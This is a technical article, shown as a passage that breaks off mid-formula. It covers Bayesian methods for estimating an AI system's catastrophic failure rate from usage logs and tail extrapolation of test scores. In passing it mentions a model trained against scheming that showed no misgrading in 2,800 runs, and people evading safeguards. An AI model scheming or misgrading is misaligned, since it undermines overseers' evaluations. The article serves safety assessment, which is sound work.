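# Combining uncertainty about the deployment mix with uncertainty about each category's tail in estimates of catastrophic failure rates

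## The aggregate failure rate and what is uncertain in it

A deployed AI system answers many kinds of query, some far more dangerous than others. To estimate how often it fails catastrophically, an assessor needs to know how common each kind of query is in use and how often the system fails on it. A catastrophic failure is any outcome the assessor has decided must almost never happen, such as the system giving usable instructions for a weapon of mass destruction or an AI agent wiping a hospital's records. Testers seldom see even one such failure before release, so they usually extrapolate the failure rates from milder results. They estimate how common each kind of query is from records of use, which are only a finite sample. Both estimates are therefore uncertain, and a range for the overall rate that reflects only one of these uncertainties will be too narrow.

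Divide all deployed queries into K non-overlapping categories, so that every query falls into exactly one. Write $w_k$ for the share of deployed queries in category k. The list of these shares, which sums to one, is the deployment mix; software engineers call it the operational profile. Write $q_k$ for the category failure rate, the probability that a query drawn from category k leads to a catastrophic failure. The aggregate failure rate is the weighted sum

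$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k q_k .$$

Suppose a model fails once in 100 million routine queries and once in 100,000 hazardous ones. If hazardous queries make up 0.1% of use, R is about $2.0\times10^{-8}$. If they make up 1%, R is about $1.1\times10^{-7}$, more than five times as high, even though the model is the same. Both mixes are invented, but the effect is familiar from ordinary software. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, give a contrived example of a web service with five categories of request. Swapping the shares of the least reliable category (10%) and the most reliable (40%), with every category's failure rate unchanged, raises the expected failure rate from 0.002648 to 0.005229.

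Language models show the same dependence for everyday errors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 90.9% on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Someone who asks nine yes/no questions for every multiple-choice question would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time, and someone who reverses that ratio would get one about 41% of the time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites these scores to argue that a reliability claim has to specify which users it applies to, and adds that the mixes in that evaluation were illustrative rather than measured.

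Each $q_k$ in the formula is also an average over queries that differ from one another, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a model's outputs are sensitive even to rewordings that keep a query's meaning. A category rate measured in testing carries over to deployment only if the test queries resemble the deployed queries in that category. Pietrantuono and colleagues assume something close to this, namely that when use changes, only the categories' shares change and the distribution of inputs within each category stays the same. They acknowledge that such assumptions are often chosen for convenience and may be wrong. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer logged queries in each category.

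### An example in numbers

Suppose a system receives three categories of query, A, B and C. All the numbers in this example are invented, and later calculations start from the same ones. The operator has a usage log, a sample of M = 10,000 deployed queries, and counts how many fall in each category. Testers have also run 2,000 test queries per category and given each a risk score. In each category, 100 scores, called exceedances, lie above a chosen threshold. The testers fit a curve for the tail to these exceedances and extend it to scores higher than any they observed.

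| Category | Queries in log ($m_k$) | Share ($w_k$) | Exceedances ($r_k$) | Estimated failure rate ($q_k$) | $w_k q_k$ | Risk share ($s_k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90% | 100 of 2,000 | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $0.09\times10^{-7}$ | 4% |
| B | 980 | 9.8% | 100 of 2,000 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $0.98\times10^{-7}$ | 47% |
| C | 20 | 0.2% | 100 of 2,000 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.00\times10^{-7}$ | 48% |

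Adding the contributions $w_k q_k$ gives an aggregate rate R of about $2.07\times10^{-7}$, or one catastrophic failure in roughly 4.8 million queries. The last column shows the risk share, $s_k = w_k q_k / R$, which is the fraction of R that comes from category k. Category C makes up 0.2% of the traffic but about half the risk.

There is little evidence for either C's share of queries or its failure rate. The share is estimated from 20 logged queries, and if the log had contained ten more from C and ten fewer from A, the estimate of R would be 24% higher. At a true failure rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, 2,000 test queries would produce 0.1 failures on average, so the testers almost certainly saw none. The failure rate is instead estimated by extending the curve fitted to the 5% of scores above the threshold to an event a thousand times rarer than crossing it. In A the same extension covers a factor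 of five million, but A contributes only 4% of the risk, so an error there matters less.

### Prior, posterior and credible interval

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about an unknown number before seeing the data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with a prior that slightly favours values near one half. This prior affects the final average as much as two extra heads and two extra tails would. The choice of prior hardly matters when data are plentiful, but it can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In the web-service example of Pietrantuono and colleagues, the category with no failures in 400 requests still gets an expected failure rate of 1 in 402, because the prior is flat, meaning that it treats every rate between zero and one as equally plausible. With the same prior, 2,000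 tests without a failure in category C give an expected rate of about 1 in 2,000, ten times the figure in the table.

The posterior is the distribution of the unknown number given the observed data. We compute it by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the data if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Three heads in ten tosses of the coin move the distribution's average from 0.5 to 0.36. The posterior is also narrower than the prior, because the tosses have made some values, such as those near 0.9, very improbable.

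A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. For the coin, the 95% credible interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side runs from about 0.14 to 0.61. An assessor who accepts the prior and the model of the tosses can say that the chance of heads lies in that range with 95% probability. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

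The aggregate rate R depends on two sets of unknowns, the shares and the category failure rates. Each set has its own posterior, and the two posteriors together imply a posterior for R. Mix uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty in R that comes from not knowing the shares, and tail uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing the category failure rates.

### Not knowing R, and plain luck

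The number of failures in the next ten million queries would be uncertain even if we knew R exactly. At $R = 2.07\times10^{-7}$, the expected number is 2.07. If queries fail independently, there is a 13% chance of no failures and a 6% chance of five or more. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty and ignorance of R epistemic uncertainty. More logs and tests reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

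The two are easy to confuse because a forecast of incidents contains both. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, multiplies query volume by estimated failure probability to get an expected number of failures. This is correct as an expectation, but it gives no range. The failure probability is also a plain average over 90 test prompts, which amounts to assuming that each prompt is equally common in deployment.

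For a range, let X be the number of failures in N deployed queries. Its variance splits into a part from luck and a part from ignorance of R:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) \approx N\,\mathrm{E}[R] + N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The luck term grows in proportion to N, while the ignorance term grows in proportion to N². In the example, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 70% of the expected count at ten million queries, but only 7% at a billion. At that larger scale, nearly all the uncertainty in an incident forecast comes from uncertainty about R, unless R is known to within a few per cent.

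Uncertainty about R also raises the chances of seeing no failures and of seeing many. As a crude example, suppose R is equally likely to be $0.07\times10^{-7}$ or $4.07\times10^{-7}$, which averages to the same $2.07\times10^{-7}$. Over ten million queries, the chance of no failures rises from 13% to 47%, and the chance of five or more rises from 6% to 19%. A record with no failures is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the high value of R occasionally produces one too.

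### Where the approach comes from

The deployment mix entered software engineering as a planning tool. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined the operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Slides by Musa (1999) illustrate this with a telephone service's operations and their probabilities, including 0.15 for processing a fax call. Musa wanted developers to spend effort in proportion to use, so that if a deadline cut testing short, the most-used operations would already have been tested the most. For rare catastrophes, this can leave a high-risk category with far too few tests. If the example's 6,000 test queries are allocated in proportion to traffic, category C gets only 12 of them, although it carries half the risk.

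An operational profile is an estimate, and researchers soon disagreed about how much its errors matter. Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, thought they matter little. According to the review by Pietrantuono and colleagues, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, compared predictions with the truth under various profiles, using a program whose faults they already knew. Profile errors left predictive accuracy "not heavily affected", although this depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

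By contrast, the review also cites experiments by Cai and colleagues in which inaccurate profiles did affect the accuracy of the estimates. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random programs and found that the error in the estimates grew with the error in the profile. Their abstract describes this growth as nonlinear, but the review reports it as linear. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the models and the case studies.

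The weighted sum suggests why both camps could be right. If the shares are wrong by amounts $\Delta w_k$, which must cancel out to zero, the error in R is

$$\Delta R = \sum_{k} \Delta w_k\,(q_k - R).$$

When every category fails about equally often, the terms in brackets are close to zero and even a poor profile adds little error. When the failure rates span several orders of magnitude, the error depends heavily on which share is wrong. In the example, moving ten logged queries from A to B raises the estimate of R by 0.5%, whereas moving them from A to C raised it by 24%. This is a reason not to rely on the reassuring results when catastrophic failures concentrate in rare categories. It does not settle the old dispute, because Pasquini and Chen both studied reliability-growth models, which predict how failures become rarer as developers remove faults and are not simple weighted sums.

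In *Total variance approach to software reliability estimation*, Adams (1996) calculated intervals for software reliability that include uncertainty about the operational profile, which avoids having to argue about whether the profile is accurate enough. He suggested describing this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. Pietrantuono and colleagues later built on his proposal.

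Work on language models took the subject up again in 2025. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a model's reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. They allow the profile's weights to be uncertain, but their theorems treat the weights as constants and their experiments substitute the sizes of benchmark datasets. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which assesses systems built from several cooperating models, warns that ignoring uncertainty about the profile makes an estimate look more precise than the evidence supports. It gives formulas for estimating the weights from a usage log but uses a declared 20/80 mix in its own case study. Zhao lists how profile uncertainty affects reliability bounds among the open research questions.

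## Uncertainty about the mix of deployed queries

Because the shares in a deployment mix must sum to one, a posterior for the mix has to cover all of them at once. The Dirichlet distribution, which Adams proposed for this purpose, has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per category and the density

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_K)=\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\prod_k\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\prod_k w_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad A=\sum_k\alpha_k ,$$

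where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial. The parameters act like counts of queries. The probability of a log with $m_k$ queries in each category is proportional to $\prod_k w_k^{m_k}$, so multiplying it by the prior only adds $m_k$ to each exponent. The posterior is again a Dirichlet, with parameters $\alpha_k+m_k$. In the running example, a prior of 1 per category and a log of 9,000, 980 and 20 queries give a Dirichlet with parameters 9,001, 981 and 21.

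For any Dirichlet, prior or posterior, the shares have these means, variances and covariances:

$$\mathrm{E}[w_k]=\frac{\alpha_k}{A},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_k)=\frac{\alpha_k(A-\alpha_k)}{A^2(A+1)},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w_j,w_k)=\frac{-\alpha_j\alpha_k}{A^2(A+1)} .$$

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of a share:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(w_k)}{\mathrm{E}[w_k]}=\sqrt{\frac{A-\alpha_k}{\alpha_k(A+1)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_k}} .$$

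The approximation holds when the category is rare, so that $(A-\alpha_k)/(A+1)$ is close to one, and when the prior adds little to the count. The relative error then depends only on the number of queries in the category, not on the size of the log. For category C, with 20 queries, the relative error is 22%, and the 95% credible interval for its share is about 0.13% to 0.31%. The relative error is 3% for B and 0.3% for A. Cutting C's relative error to 10% would take 100 queries from C, which would require a log of about 50,000 queries.

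The covariance is always negative. If C's share in deployment is larger than in the log, the extra share has to come from A and B, and nearly all of it comes from A because A is much larger than B. A's failure rate is tiny, so its smaller share barely offsets the added risk from C.

All of this assumes that the logged queries are independent draws from deployment, but real users send queries in bursts. If the 20 queries from C came from four users who sent five each, the log effectively contains four independent pieces of evidence about C, and the relative error is about 50%. Sampling one query per user or per conversation reduces this problem, though the assessor must then reweight the sample to estimate each category's share of queries.

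### Categories with no logged queries

Suppose the assessor adds a fourth category, D, for very hazardous requests, and the log of 10,000 queries contains none. The posterior for D's share then comes almost entirely from the prior. Three common priors give each category a weight of 1 (the flat prior), 1/2 (the Jeffreys prior), or 1/K, which makes the whole prior worth a single query. The last column below compares D's contribution to R with the earlier estimate of R, $2.07\times10^{-7}$, assuming that D's failure rate is $5\times10^{-4}$, ten times C's.

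| Prior per category | Expected share of D | 95% upper limit | Amount added to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.030% | 24% |
| 1/2 | 0.005% | 0.019% | 12% |
| 1/K (here 1/4) | 0.0025% | 0.012% | 6% |

The same priors give category C effective counts of 21, 20.5 and 20.25, which differ by less than 4%, while the counts for D differ by a factor of four. The 1/K prior also produces a very skewed posterior for D's share, with a median of about 0.0004%, a sixth of the mean.

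Leaving the prior out is worse, because a category with a zero count would have its share fixed at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Pietrantuono and colleagues leave it out in one example, using the counts from the first 4,000 observed requests directly as the Dirichlet parameters. This is harmless there because their smallest count is 300.

The answer also depends on how finely the assessor divides the unseen queries. The next table shows the total expected share of D when the assessor keeps it as one category or splits it into ten or a thousand, with no logged queries in any of them.

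| Prior per category | D whole | D split into 10 | D split into 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 9.1% |
| 1/2 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 1/K | 0.0025% | 0.0077% | 0.010% |

With a prior of 1 and a thousand subcategories, the expected share of traffic from requests that nobody has yet made is 9.1%. This absurd figure comes purely from how the categories were subdivided. The 1/K prior distorts the estimate much less because its total weight can never exceed that of one query, but D's share still quadruples.

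When two categories in a Dirichlet distribution merge, their parameters add. An assessor can therefore choose a prior count for D as a whole, say 1/2, and divide it among D's subcategories, so that the total stays the same however many there are. The assessor still has to choose that total. If they cannot defend a single value, they can try several and report the range of results.

### What published usage data contain

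The log in the example is small by current standards. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that uses language models to summarise conversations with its assistant Claude, cluster similar ones and name the clusters, without people reading the conversations. The paper applied the system to a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations. The largest broad group, web and mobile application development, accounted for just over 10% of the conversations, and the broad groups contained thousands of narrow clusters.

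A sample of one million conversations would contain about 2,000 from a category with a 0.2% share, for a relative sampling error of 2.2%. Even a 0.01% category would have an error of only 10%. The Dirichlet posterior would therefore be narrow, but it would not account for clusters missing from the published data, conversations missing from the sample, or conversations assigned to the wrong category.

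To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how private information might leak from the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cutoff. If that is the rule, a cluster missing from the published data could have had anywhere from 0 to 49 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, under a flat prior, the expected share of such a cluster is about 25 in a million, compared with about 1 in a million for a true zero, so treating a missing cluster as a zero would understate its share by a factor of about 25. An assessor inside the company who can see the counts before filtering does not have this problem.

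Anthropic has continued the work in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) labelled transcripts from November 2025 by asking Claude specific questions about them. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the March edition used a sample of one million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, drawn from Claude.ai and the company's API, which lets software call the model.

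Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report the largest published sample of ChatGPT usage in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, which avoids counting a long conversation many times. They adjusted the sampling weights to keep the sample proportional to total message volume. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of usage, and computer programming made up 4.2%.

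These topics are too broad for estimating catastrophic risk. The sample also excludes business customers, logged-out users, people who opted out of sharing messages for training, self-reported minors, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Those exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use. But people who seek dangerous help are presumably more likely than others to lose their accounts or delete their conversations, so a mix estimated from such a sample probably understates the share of hazardous queries.

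OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports much smaller shares. The company estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The corresponding shares of weekly users are higher, at 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15%, but the message shares are the relevant ones because R is a rate per query. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so an assessor would have to divide them into non-overlapping groups before using them in the weighted sum.

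### Surveys with unknown cell sizes

Suppose only half of category C's queries reach the log, because the operator has banned the senders of the other half, while all queries in A and B are logged. No one could detect the missing queries from the counts alone. Correcting for them doubles C's count from 20 to 40, raises its share from 0.20% to 0.40%, and increases the estimate of R by 48%.

Survey statisticians deal with the same problem. They divide a population into cells, for instance by age, sex and education, and estimate the population average as the sum of each cell's share times its average answer, which has the same form as R. A census usually supplies the cell sizes, but sometimes the statistician has to estimate them too. *Bayesian Nonparametric Weighted Sampling Inference* (Si, Pillai and Gelman, 2013) treats the case where the only available information is a survey weight for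 each person in the sample, inversely proportional to that person's chance of being sampled.

In the notation used here, let $a_k$ be the chance that a query from category k enters the log. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, the distribution of repeated independent draws from a fixed set of categories, with probabilities

$$\Pr(\text{a logged query is in } k)=\frac{a_k w_k}{\sum_j a_j w_j} .$$

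Si and colleagues put a flat prior on the unknown cell sizes and infer them from the counts and the weights. They also fit a smooth curve for the average answer as a function of the weight, so estimates for cells with little data draw on data from cells with similar weights. An operator that knows how it sampled its log can infer the shares in the same way. If it samples flagged conversations at ten times the normal rate, it knows the ratio of the $a_k$ exactly and gets ten times as many rare queries to count. The $a_k$ for banned users and deleted chats are guesses, so they need their own priors.

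Errors in the estimated sizes of many small cells largely cancel when no single cell dominates the total. In one survey application, Si and colleagues had 297 births spread over 161 cells, most of which contained only one or two. By the $1/\sqrt{m_k}$ rule, the size of such a cell is uncertain by 70% to 100%. Even so, the overall estimate of the proportion of mothers who received public support was 20%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. For catastrophic failures, one cell may well dominate, as C does among the rare categories of the example, and the errors in the other cells are then too small to cancel its error.

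Empty cells caused more trouble because the model treats the cells in the sample as the only ones that exist. In a simulation with 12 cells and 1,000 respondents, the 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 96 cells, some of which were always empty, and much more uneven weights, the figure fell to 85% for the same kind of outcome. Part of that drop came from rare respondents with extreme weights and extreme answers, not from empty cells. Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities*, note that empty cells require additional pooling, for example through priors that link related cells.

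Usage categories often combine several attributes, such as topic, language and product. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes a survey of about 2,000 New York City residents a year. The sample was large enough to estimate the share of white women, but too sparse for finer groups, such as married white women aged 30 to 45 who had not finished high school. The usual remedy is to match the totals for each attribute and each pair of attributes, and to assume that the attributes otherwise interact as little as possible. This assumption is risky for hazardous queries. Chemistry questions, API access and attempts to evade safeguards may each be common, and their combination may be far more common than the separate totals imply if the same people are responsible for all three.

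### Queries in the wrong category

So far we have assumed that the counts $m_k$ are correct. In practice a classifier, usually a language model, assigns each logged query to a category, and even a small error rate can fill a rare category with more misclassified queries than ones that belong there.

Let t be the classifier's detection rate for category C, the share of real C queries that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of all other queries that it flags by mistake. The flagged share p is

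$$p=t\,w_C+f\,(1-w_C),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_C=\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

If the true share is 0.2%, a classifier with a perfect detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will produce 20 true positives and about 100 false positives among 10,000 logged queries. The apparent share is then 1.2%, six times the true share. If the false positives all come from category A, the estimate of R rises from $2.07\times10^{-7}$ to $7.07\times10^{-7}$.

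The formula removes the bias, since (1.2% − 1%)/(1 − 1%) is about 0.2%, but it does not restore the lost precision. The flagged count of 120 varies by about 11 from one log to another. The corrected count has the same variation, so it is 20 ± 11, a relative error of 55% instead of 22%. The false-positive rate is also an estimate. If the assessor measured it on 10,000 hand-labelled queries from outside C, the corrected count is about 20 ± 15. With 1,000 labelled queries, it is about 20 ± 34, which hardly distinguishes C from an empty category. The formula can also return a negative share. A Bayesian version avoids this by allowing only shares between zero and one, and it gives f and t their own posteriors.

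Checking the flagged queries usually takes less work. If reviewers read all 120 and confirm 20, the relative error returns to 22%, not counting error from queries the classifier missed. If the classifier detects 80% of the relevant queries, the 20 confirmed ones represent 25. Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from doing this check. Chatterji and colleagues arranged their study so that no researcher saw any user's messages. Under such a rule, another classifier would have to do the second check, and its errors may resemble the first one's.

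Published validation results are too coarse to supply f for a rare category. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio recovered the correct broad category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels on 149 messages from a public collection of chats. Cohen's kappa for topic was 0.56, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of human annotators agreed less, at 0.47, so some of the disagreement reflects vague categories rather than a poor classifier. On average, 149 messages would contain 0.3 examples of a category with a 0.2% share.

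OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can considerably change the numbers it reports for rare categories, and that it accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Its post gives the shares without error rates. If the true share were 0.01%, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would make about half of the flagged messages false alarms.

With more than two categories, t and f become a table of probabilities $c_{jk}$ that a query from category k gets the label j, and the labelled shares are $p_j=\sum_k c_{jk}w_k$. Most entries have little effect on R. In the ChatGPT study, the classifier mostly confused information seeking with practical guidance, which barely changes R if the two categories have similar failure rates. Validation should focus on the errors that move queries into or out of the most dangerous categories.

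### Mixes that vary by week, region or product

A single Dirichlet posterior describes one fixed mix, but the real mix changes over time and differs between products. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, which can show a difference between weekdays and weekends but not a seasonal change like the rise in tax questions. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that coding and office tasks were more common through the API, while education and writing were more common on Claude.ai.

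A hierarchical prior describes this variation by adding a level. Each period, region or product has its own mix, and all these mixes come from a common Dirichlet with parameters $\varphi\pi_1,\dots,\varphi\pi_K$. Here $\pi_k$ is the average share of category k, and the concentration φ determines how closely the individual mixes resemble the average. A share varies between periods with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_{k})=\frac{\pi_k(1-\pi_k)}{\varphi+1}.$$

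Suppose φ is 1,000 and C's average share is 0.2%. The weekly share then has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, or 71% of its mean. Longer logs of past queries cannot reduce the uncertainty about next week's share below this level, because even knowing the average exactly is only as informative as a log of φ queries from that week. The average share over a whole year is less uncertain. Over 50 weeks, independent weekly swings partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to about 10% of the mean, though a lasting trend would not cancel.

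The same prior helps with small logs. If a new region has 1,000 logged queries, six of them from C, the raw share is 0.6%. The prior counts as another 1,000 queries, two of them from C, so the hierarchical posterior estimate is 8 out of 2,000, or 0.4%, halfway between the region's own figure and the general average of 0.2%.

The assessor has to estimate φ from the variation between periods, and there are usually few periods. With eight weeks of data, the estimated variance between weeks has a relative error of around 50%, so φ needs a prior as well. A single φ also has to fit every category. As a crude test of this, personal use of 35% on the five weekdays and 49% on the two weekend days corresponds to a φ of about 58. Applied to category C, that value would give the daily share a standard deviation almost three times its mean. Anthropic's weekend figures are no evidence that the share of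 rare hazardous requests varies that much. Weekends are also predictable, so it makes more sense to give weekdays and weekends separate average mixes and use φ only for the remaining variation.

The Dirichlet has another restriction, which is that its shares always correlate negatively. Hazardous categories may well rise together, for example when a new way of evading safeguards spreads online and people try it on everything. The logistic-normal distribution allows for this. It gives each category a score $\eta_k$, draws the scores from a multivariate normal distribution with any pattern of correlations, and converts them to shares:

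$$w_k=\frac{e^{\eta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}} .$$

If the shares of B and C each have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, the standard deviation of R is about 34% of its mean when the shares vary independently and 48% when they rise and fall together. A Dirichlet cannot represent the second case, but a logistic-normal can. For 20 categories, however, the logistic-normal has 190 variances and covariances, far more than a few months of weekly logs can determine, while the Dirichlet has only one parameter beyond the average mix. Updating the logistic-normal also requires simulation rather than just adding counts. A reasonable compromise is to let one shared factor raise or lower the shares of all the hazardous categories and to treat the remaining variation as independent.

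### When the profile changes for good

Hierarchical priors suit mixes that fluctuate around a stable average, but sometimes the average itself moves. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because coding was moving to the API. After a lasting change, old queries bias estimates of the current mix, but discarding them leaves less data.

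Pietrantuono and colleagues handle this by running several Dirichlet models, each using a different length of history. After each batch of incoming requests, they compare the models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the latest counts, and use the model that predicted those counts best. They also considered a weighted mixture of an old and a new profile, but such a mixture is generally not a single Dirichlet and is harder to compute.

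In the main illustration, requests arrive in batches of 40, and five categories each receive 20% of them until the shares change after 800 requests. One model uses the entire history, while a short-memory model uses only the latest batch. When the new shares are 10%, 5%, 30%, 25% and 30%, the short-memory model predicts clearly better from batch 20 until about batch 150, after which the two are hard to tell apart. By then 6,000 requests have arrived, and the 800 old ones make up only 13% of the full history. If one category instead jumps to 60%, the short-memory model's advantage is much larger.

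They also tested the method on five web services for processing text. After a moderate change in profile, the average error in the estimated failure probability was 0.048 for the estimate made during testing, 0.029 when they updated it with all later data, and 0.005 when they also selected the length of history. After a larger change, the errors were 0.084, 0.054 and 0.019. They ran each scenario only once, and the services failed on 2% to 29% of requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about rare catastrophes.

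Rare categories make the method harder to use. A batch of 40 queries contains 0.08 queries from category C on average, so the Bayes factor mostly reflects how well each model predicts A and B. Even an assessor who knew that C's share was either 0.2% or 0.4% would need roughly 3,000 queries to reach ten-to-one odds that it had doubled. Restarting from a flat prior also inflates the estimate of C's share. After 40 queries with none from C, a prior count of 1 per category gives C an expected share of 1 in 43, or 2.3%, more than ten times its earlier value. The assessor can avoid this by restarting from a weak version of the old mix. If that version counts as 1,000 queries, two of them from C, the expected share after the same 40 queries is 0.19%.

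## Uncertainty about the failure rate within each category

The simplest evidence about a category's failure rate is the number of failures, x, in n independent queries from that category. With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a Beta distribution, and updating again means adding counts. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior, with mean (a + x)/(a + b + n). For example, *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) derives the posterior Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2) from the Jeffreys prior.

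This works well when some runs fail. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one fine-tuned model on a coding task. Under the Jeffreys prior, the expected failure rate is $8.5\times10^{-5}$, and the 95% credible interval runs from $3.8\times10^{-5}$ to $1.5\times10^{-4}$, a factor of about four even with 100,000 runs.

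With no failures, the prior takes over. The table shows three posteriors after 2,000 tests without a failure.

| Prior | Expected rate | 95% upper limit | Probability that q is below $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | $9.6\times10^{-4}$ | 5% |
| Beta(1, 1,000,000) | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | 63% |

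The last prior gives a rate of one in a million even before any testing, because it amounts to assuming a million earlier queries without a failure. The 2,000 real queries only raise the probability in the final column from 63.2% to 63.3%. The chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 tests is 99.8% if the true rate is $10^{-6}$ and still 82% if it is $10^{-4}$, so the result favours the lower rate by odds of only 1.2 to 1. Under the flat prior, reaching an upper limit of $10^{-6}$ would take about three million tests without a failure.

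Reichherzer and colleagues note that published evaluations often report zero observed failures. In one of their examples, a model trained against scheming showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which under the flat prior still allows a misgrading rate of about one in 900.

### Extending the tail beyond the tests

The risk scores of the same 2,000 queries tell the testers more, because they show how close each query came to a failure. Write X for the score, u for the threshold and r for the number of exceedances. Under fairly general conditions, a theorem by Pickands says that the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow*, give its form, from which the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y is

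$$\Pr(X-u>y\mid X>u)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ sets the size of typical excesses, and the shape ξ sets how the tail falls off. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of y. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite score. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential tail $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

If the catastrophic level lies a distance $y_c$ above the threshold, the estimated failure rate is the share of test queries above the threshold times the probability of going on to that level:

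$$\hat q=\frac{r}{n}\left(1+\hat\xi\,\frac{y_c}{\hat\sigma}\right)^{-1/\hat\xi}.$$

The extrapolation distance L measures how much of this estimate comes from the curve. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share above the threshold to the estimated failure rate, $L=\ln\big((r/n)/\hat q\big)$. In the running example, L is 15.4 for category A, 10.8 for B and 6.9 for C. For an exponential tail, L equals $y_c/\sigma$, the number of average excesses between the threshold and the catastrophic level. The highest of 100 exponential excesses is expected to lie about 5.2 average excesses above the threshold. The catastrophic level in C is therefore a little beyond the highest expected score, while in A it is about three times as far above the threshold as that score.

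### Exceeding a level and failing on average

The formula gives the probability that a query's score passes a level. This equals the category's failure rate only if every query above the level fails and every query below it succeeds. A language model samples its answers at random, so the same query can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the two apart. They define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of many queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. The category failure rate q corresponds to this last quantity, because it is the average elicitation probability,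 an integral over the whole distribution:

$$q=\mathrm{E}[p]=\int_0^1\Pr(p>t)\,dt .$$

The two can differ by orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues use the score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which stretches probabilities between zero and one over the whole number line, and assume that its tail is exponential. Write σ for the scale of that tail and a for 1/σ. Then $\Pr(-\ln p<s)$ is proportional to $s^a$, and if this holds for all the queries that matter, the average elicitation probability divided by the share of queries above one half is

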